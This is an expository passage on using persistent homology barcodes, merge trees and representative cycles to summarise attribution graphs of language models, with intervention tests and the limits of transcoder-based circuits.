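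Sheng and Fu (2026) show in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that the method of comparison matters as much as the extraction. They trained small transformers to predict the next step of a proof and compared the ten most connected attention heads in two of them. The overlap was 0.67 when they broke ties by list order and 0.03 when they broke ties at random. Barcodes avoid this problem because two edges with equal weights give the same barcode in either order. A barcode built from ranks would have the same problem unless tied edges shared a rank.

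When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model, the overlap between groups of connections was 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly higher than the 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size. They also found that different extraction choices ranked three training conditions in the same order by circuit size, but they caution that this does not show that the same components were found. A barcode could likewise be repeatable simply because it depends on size. Sheng and Fu recommend that every study state its extraction rule, pruning threshold, tie-breaking rule and random baseline. A study of barcodes should also state the order in which nodes and edges enter.

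### Outcomes for and against

Before running the test, the analyst should decide how large a gain would be worthwhile. Two points of AUC would be reasonable for arithmetic, given a standard error of about one point. The following results would then count in favour of the persistence summary:

- Adding the barcode to all the other features raises the AUC on new problems by at least that amount, and the interval excludes zero.
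- Most of the gain disappears when the barcodes come from graphs with shuffled weights.
- The gain remains among graphs of similar size and position.
- Some of it remains on a new task and with a different transcoder.

The second result matters most for any claim about topology. A gain that remains after shuffling could still help detect errors, but a better description of the edge weights would probably provide the same gain with less computation.

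The summary would fail as an error detector if quantiles of the weights detected errors just as well, if its advantage vanished after matching graphs by size, or if rewording a prompt changed the barcode as much as a mistake does. Barcodes could still be useful for other questions. A model that adds two numbers incorrectly may use the same routes as one that adds them correctly, with a different digit feature active at the end. The two graphs could then have the same shape, and a summary without feature labels could not distinguish them.

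The barcode might also match the fixed-level statistics without adding to them. If the AUC of those statistics varied a lot with the pruning level, the barcode would be a reasonable replacement, since the analyst would no longer have to tune that level for each task. If their AUC stayed about the same at every level, the fixed-level statistics would be the better choice because they are easier to compute and explain.

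## Tracing a summary back to features and causes

A barcode lists thresholds without feature names. If two prompts have different barcodes, an analyst still has to find out which features account for the difference and whether the model relies on them. Some names are easy to recover because union-find processes edges one at a time, so a program can store the edge behind each event. Finding out whether the model relies on a feature requires an intervention.

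### Merge trees

Every finite H0 bar ends when an edge joins two groups of nodes, so the bar can be traced to that edge. The merge tree also records which groups were joined. *From Trees to Barcodes and Back Again II* (Curry, Desha and colleagues, 2021) places each birth and merger at a height equal to its threshold. In the undirected five-node example, the mergers are as follows.

| Threshold | Merging edge | First group | Second group |
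|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Dallas – Texas | Dallas | Texas |
| 0.8 | capital – "say a capital" | capital | "say a capital" |
| 0.6 | Texas – Austin | Dallas, Texas | Austin |
| 0.5 | "say a capital" – Austin | Dallas, Texas, Austin | capital, "say a capital" |

Unlike the number 0.5 alone, the last merger suggests the hypothesis that the model identifies the state and the request for a capital separately, then combines them at the answer.

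With edge scores from the pruning algorithm instead, a single group grows one node at a time, and this hypothesis loses its support.

If all nodes enter at the start, no bar belongs to a particular node, because any of the tied components could count as the one that ends. Letting each node enter at its influence value removes most of these ties. In the directed example, the node Dallas then begins the bar from 0.71 to 0.43, and the edge Texas → Austin ends it.

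*A Lattice-Theoretic Perspective on the Persistence Map*, a 2022 paper on merge trees, calls the barcode an "adjacency free" description of the tree. Even with five nodes, the barcode leaves out a lot of information about the tree. There are 10 ways to choose the first pair to merge, then 6, then 3, then 1, which makes 180 merge trees with named nodes. If all nodes enter together, all 180 have the same barcode. The count matches the general formula Curry and colleagues give for n mergers, (n + 1)! n! / 2ⁿ.

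Fewer trees fit a barcode when the births differ, because a component can merge only into an older one that outlasts it. If we then count the bars that contain each finite bar, the product of these counts is the number of possible trees. For four finite bars, this is at most 4! = 24.

### Representative cycles

For a loop, the stored edge is the one that closed it, but the other edges are not always clear. A representative cycle is a specific closed loop of edges that stands for an H1 bar. When Dallas – Austin enters at 0.3, there is only one candidate, the triangle of Dallas, Texas and Austin. When Texas – "say a capital" enters at 0.2, there are two:

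- the triangle of Texas, "say a capital" and Austin;
- the four-sided loop from Dallas to Texas to "say a capital" to Austin and back to Dallas.

The second loop is the first plus the older triangle. Either can represent the new bar, which records only that the number of independent loops rose by one. In general, the kth loop to appear in a bare graph has 2^(k−1) possible representatives, counting combinations of separate loops. A pruned attribution graph can have thousands of independent loops, so there are too many candidates to list.

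The usual solution is to choose the shortest cycle. This is easy in a bare graph, where it only requires finding the shortest route between the ends of the new edge that does not use the edge itself. From Texas to "say a capital", the route through Austin has two steps and the route through Dallas and Austin has three, so the chosen cycle is the triangle through Texas, Austin and "say a capital".

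A flag complex makes the problem harder, because a loop can also slide across filled triangles without changing its class. Li, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Cycle Representatives in Persistent Homology using Linear Programming*, compare ways of shortening such loops. The basic problem starts from any representative z and looks for the smallest cycle of the form

x = z + ∂q,

where q is a combination of filled triangles and ∂q is its boundary. Size can mean the number of edges with a nonzero coefficient in x (the ℓ0 norm) or the sum of the absolute coefficients (the ℓ1 norm). The first is easier to interpret but has no known efficient algorithm in general. The second is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. One can also weight edges by length, or minimise the triangles inside the loop instead of the edges around it.

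Li and colleagues found that solving the easier problem is usually good enough. Almost all its solutions had coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, and for those solutions the two sizes agree. In most of their datasets, shortening the loops took longer than finding the initial ones, and the time depended heavily on the software. Results for random clique complexes differed from those for point clouds, so an attribution graph may not behave like either.

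The shortest loop may not be the most informative. An analyst asking how "Dallas" affects the answer would prefer the four-sided loop, which compares the direct route from Dallas with the longest indirect one. If the transcoder has split Texas into near-duplicate features, a short loop may also consist of Dallas, Austin and two of those features.

### A chain and a star

Suppose four features, P, Q, R and S, contribute to the output "Austin" in one of two ways:

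- **Chain:** S → R → Q → P → Austin, with weights of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 in that order.
- **Star:** P, Q, R and S all feed Austin directly, with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5.

Both graphs have H0 deaths at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and neither has a loop, so their barcodes are identical. Their merge trees are also identical, even with the nodes named, because in both graphs P joins Austin first, then Q, R and S join one at a time. Only the merging edges differ. At 0.8, for example, Q connects to P in the chain and to Austin in the star.

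Suppressing P in the chain would cut every other feature off from the answer, whereas in the star it would remove one of four contributions. To predict such effects, an analyst therefore needs to store the merging edges as well as the tree.

Three other changes leave the undirected barcode as it was, provided the sizes of the edge values stay the same:

- **Reversing edges.** A feature that feeds four others looks the same as one that four others feed.
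- **Flipping signs.** An edge that counts against the answer enters at the same threshold as an equally strong one that supports it.
- **Relabelling features.** Replacing Dallas, Texas and Austin with Oakland, California and Sacramento changes the content and keeps the shape.

Storing the direction, sign and label of each merging edge restores the information missing for that edge, but not for the thousands of edges that close loops.

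### Testing a merging edge

Some published interventions resemble a test of an H0 bar. If two groups of features stay separate until a low threshold, suppressing one should have little effect on the other, even if both affect the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found this pattern when a model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Suppressing either the features for "sport" or those for Michael Jordan greatly reduced the answer's logit but had a smaller effect on the other group.

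Their study of 36 + 59 gives a more detailed example. One group of features handles the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the last-digit feature for 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the other mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. (Suppressing the feature for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.) They chose the groups by hand and did not compute barcodes.

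A test of merging edges would need to measure indirect effects, such as whether changing "capital" affects "Austin" through "say a capital". Ameisen and colleagues point out that if attention patterns stay frozen, a direct effect of one feature on another is nearly certain to appear, because the edge weight was calculated from the same linear connection. Suppressing "say a capital" and watching the logit for "Austin" would therefore prove little.

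Suppressing a node affects every node it feeds. Texas feeds both Austin and "say a capital", so suppressing it tests both edges at once. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) separates these effects by intervening on one edge at a time. For Texas → Austin, this means removing Texas's contribution to Austin while "say a capital" still receives its usual input.

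The test could then run as follows:

1. Choose a merging edge and a feature upstream of it.
2. Suppress the upstream feature and record the change in a feature or logit beyond the edge.
3. Cut the edge, repeat the suppression, and calculate how much of the effect has disappeared.
4. Do the same for a control edge that closed a loop instead of joining two groups. Match it on weight, the layers it spans, the activation of its source and the total input of its target.
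5. Compare the two kinds of edge over many prompts.

Stronger edges already connect the two ends of a control edge, so cutting it should remove less of the effect than cutting a merging edge. If cutting merging edges and control edges of the same weight gives similar results, the barcode adds no information beyond the list of weights.

The prediction could fail because the tree ignores the direction of edges. In the five-node graph, cutting "say a capital" → Austin lowers the threshold at which the two groups join from 0.5 to 0.2, where Texas → "say a capital" joins them instead. The undirected tree therefore shows a weaker link between the groups, but the remaining edge leads into the capital group, so that group can no longer affect the answer.

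The interventions need the same settings for both kinds of edge, because choosing the best setting for merging edges alone would bias the comparison. Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply activations by a negative number, since setting them to zero often changes the output too little, and they report the range of layers with the largest effect. The size of the factor also matters, since in the acronym example a group containing a single feature had only a minor effect on the answer at −1 but a visible one at −5.

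Existing checks of edge weights mostly cover strong edges. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) used 300 conversations to compare weights with measured effects for the 40 strongest cross-layer edges in each graph of sparse autoencoder features, and found substantial agreement. A merging edge that joins two large groups at a low threshold would often fall outside the top 40.

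### Weak edges that matter and strong ones that don't

A transcoder feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. Suppose a feature needs an input of 1.0 and receives 0.95 through one edge and 0.06 through another. The second edge supplies only 6% of the input, but removing it switches the feature off. Removing a small edge can also change the model's answer when two candidates have nearly equal logits.

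A strong edge may have little effect on the choice between two answers because the same feature supports both equally. For example, a "say a capital" feature might equally support "Austin" and "Sacramento".

Redundancy can also hide an edge's importance. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied three edges in GPT-2 that form a single path from the input to the output. With all other edges set to zero, this path alone chose the right name on 86.7% of IOI prompts. They then cut these edges in the otherwise complete model:

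| Edges cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Testing the edges one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. They form one path, which a single cut already breaks, so the added damage from a second cut must involve other routes that use the same edges. A test of a barcode should therefore also cut edges in pairs, or cut every edge between the two groups that merge and compare the result with the same test on a random division into groups of the same sizes.

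Large mismatches between weight and effect seem to be uncommon in attribution graphs. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time, they found relatively few pairs with high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect. That experiment could not detect the kind of redundancy shown in the table.

### Limits inherited from the attribution graph

Merging edges can identify only what the graph contains, and the graph treats attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question that asks when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but not to the computation that identified 1945 as correct. A barcode of this graph would describe a simple copying operation and omit that harder computation.

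Interventions that keep attention frozen also miss effects that occur through changes in attention. Running each intervention twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free to change, would show how much of the effect the graph leaves out.

Error nodes also limit tracing, because a route stops when it reaches one. If error nodes supply most of the input to both ends of a merging edge, the edge's name is little help in finding where the information came from.

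The transcoder may also compute its outputs differently from the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph built with a transcoder first explains the substitute model. The paper also notes that in the swap from Texas to California, researchers read the effect from the original model's output. Such experiments connect the graph to the original model.

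Good imitation is not enough to close this gap. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), researchers trained transcoders on a model whose true features they knew. The normalised error was only 0.01, yet the directions learned for feature outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model had the same most likely token as a 0.6-billion-parameter model 98.7% of the time, and concludes that poor transcoders were not the reason a circuit was missing. That conclusion is too strong, because different internal steps can produce the same outputs.

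*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets a better standard, which is that a change to the replacement model should have the same effect as the same change to the original. By this standard, the graphs are most reliable across small numbers of layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that one layer after a perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. A hypothesis that spans many layers therefore needs more checking than one about neighbouring layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed improvement in which the transcoder is trained to match the model's derivatives as well as its outputs.

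The type of transcoder can change a chain into something more like a star. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in the first layer. On one capital-city prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. If the original model does repeat the step across layers, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but less faithful.

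### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a faithful graph may not give a unique explanation. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 for sets of edges that perform a task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. On IOI, this gave two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both scored 100%. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Across eight other benchmark tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%. The layers that supplied the edges also differed, so the two circuits would probably have different barcodes despite behaving the same way.

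Low overlap does not make the circuits independent. Removing the first IOI circuit left 1,193 of the second one's 1,289 edges, but the remaining model chose the right name only 46% of the time. Either the 96 shared edges matter far out of proportion to their number, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is ablated.

There is other evidence for a shared core. Across 20 searches, the circuits had only 11 edges in common, but those 11 alone scored over 90%. When Chen, Jin and colleagues excluded the three-edge path from the search, they could not find a good circuit for the whole task. They could still find one for each of its two sentence patterns separately, so they conclude that no edge is essential. The evidence against a unique circuit is stronger than the evidence against a common core.

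An unpruned attribution graph avoids part of this problem because it includes the contributions of all active features on a prompt, while a circuit search returns one sufficient set. A barcode of the full graph therefore does not depend on which circuit a search finds. The problem returns when an analyst names a few merging edges as the mechanism, because another set might reproduce the behaviour equally well.

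### When a faithfulness score prefers the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) showed that choosing the circuit with the highest faithfulness score can select the wrong one. It compared circuits of equal size on four tasks. The faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output distribution matched the full model's on one set of prompts. The quality measure was how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on another set, which for three of the tasks meant giving the same answers. Both measurements replaced everything outside the circuit with signals from other prompts.

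The score ranked the worse of two circuits higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four automated search methods produced the circuits. The mistakes were usually small, with an average loss of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Replacing the outside signals with zeros raised the error rate to between 38% and 44%, and the average loss reached 11.8 points for one method.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to context distortion, in which the circuit receives inputs it would not normally get, so the score partly measures how well the circuit tolerates them. To test this, they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits in 100 wrongly ranked pairs. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, on new prompts as well as the ones used in the search. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair and needed only one to succeed, so the result shows that context can cause the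 error, not that it is always the main cause. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily any ranking flips. The quality measure also uses replaced signals, so it does not directly measure the intact model.

Cutting one connection in an otherwise intact model is a safer test of merging edges than running a group of features alone, because it disturbs the context less. It also helps to report both the change in the output distribution and whether the answer changed, and to repeat the test with more than one kind of replacement signal.

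### Whether a shape can explain

Some philosophers of science hold that a system's topology can explain its behaviour without an account of its parts. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, applies this view to AI, using a schema by the philosopher Daniel Kostić. A topological property F explains an empirical property G if four conditions hold:

1. The system has F.
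2. It, or a related system, has G.
3. If F had been different, G would have been different.
4. F answers the question of why G holds.

Rabiza's clearest example is a small network that must separate points in the middle of a line from points on both sides. With one hidden unit and a smooth, steadily rising activation function, the network can stretch the line but cannot reorder the points. The middle class stays between the two parts of the other class, so no single cut-off separates them. This explains why every such network with one unit fails, whatever its weights. Adding a second unit solves the problem.

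The approach has advantages for large models. Rabiza argues that some networks have too many interacting parts for a part-by-part account to be useful, and that a structural property is easier to track and may apply to many models. The approach also suits some questions better. For example, the existence of two separate routes is a good explanation of why a model gives the same answer when any single feature is removed, whatever the features are called.

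Opponents, whom Rabiza calls mechanistic "imperialists", argue that such accounts are really mechanistic explanations or doubt that they explain anything. On their view, a summary without named parts and interventions describes a circuit but doesn't explain it. The chain and the star support their case because the two circuits have the same barcode but react differently when an analyst suppresses P, so the barcode cannot explain the reaction.

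The two sides are closer on evidence than on theory. Rabiza accepts that a correlation does not satisfy the third condition, and classifies many topological results on neural networks as "candidate explanations". One of the better-supported cases is an image classifier whose first-layer filters tend to form a circle. When researchers fixed the filters in that arrangement, the network performed better on a new dataset than with random or ordinary learned filters. This shows that adding the shape helps, but they did not test removing it from a trained network.

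The third condition is hard to test for a barcode because, as Rabiza notes, changing one topological property usually changes several other properties too. For example, suppressing a feature to separate two groups also changes the total influence and the number of active features. A cleaner experiment would edit the local replacement model, moving weight between edges so that the groups join earlier or later while each node's total input and output stay the same. If the response to suppressing one group then changed as predicted from the barcode, the shape would explain something about the replacement model. Extending that explanation to the language model would require a corresponding intervention on the language model itself.
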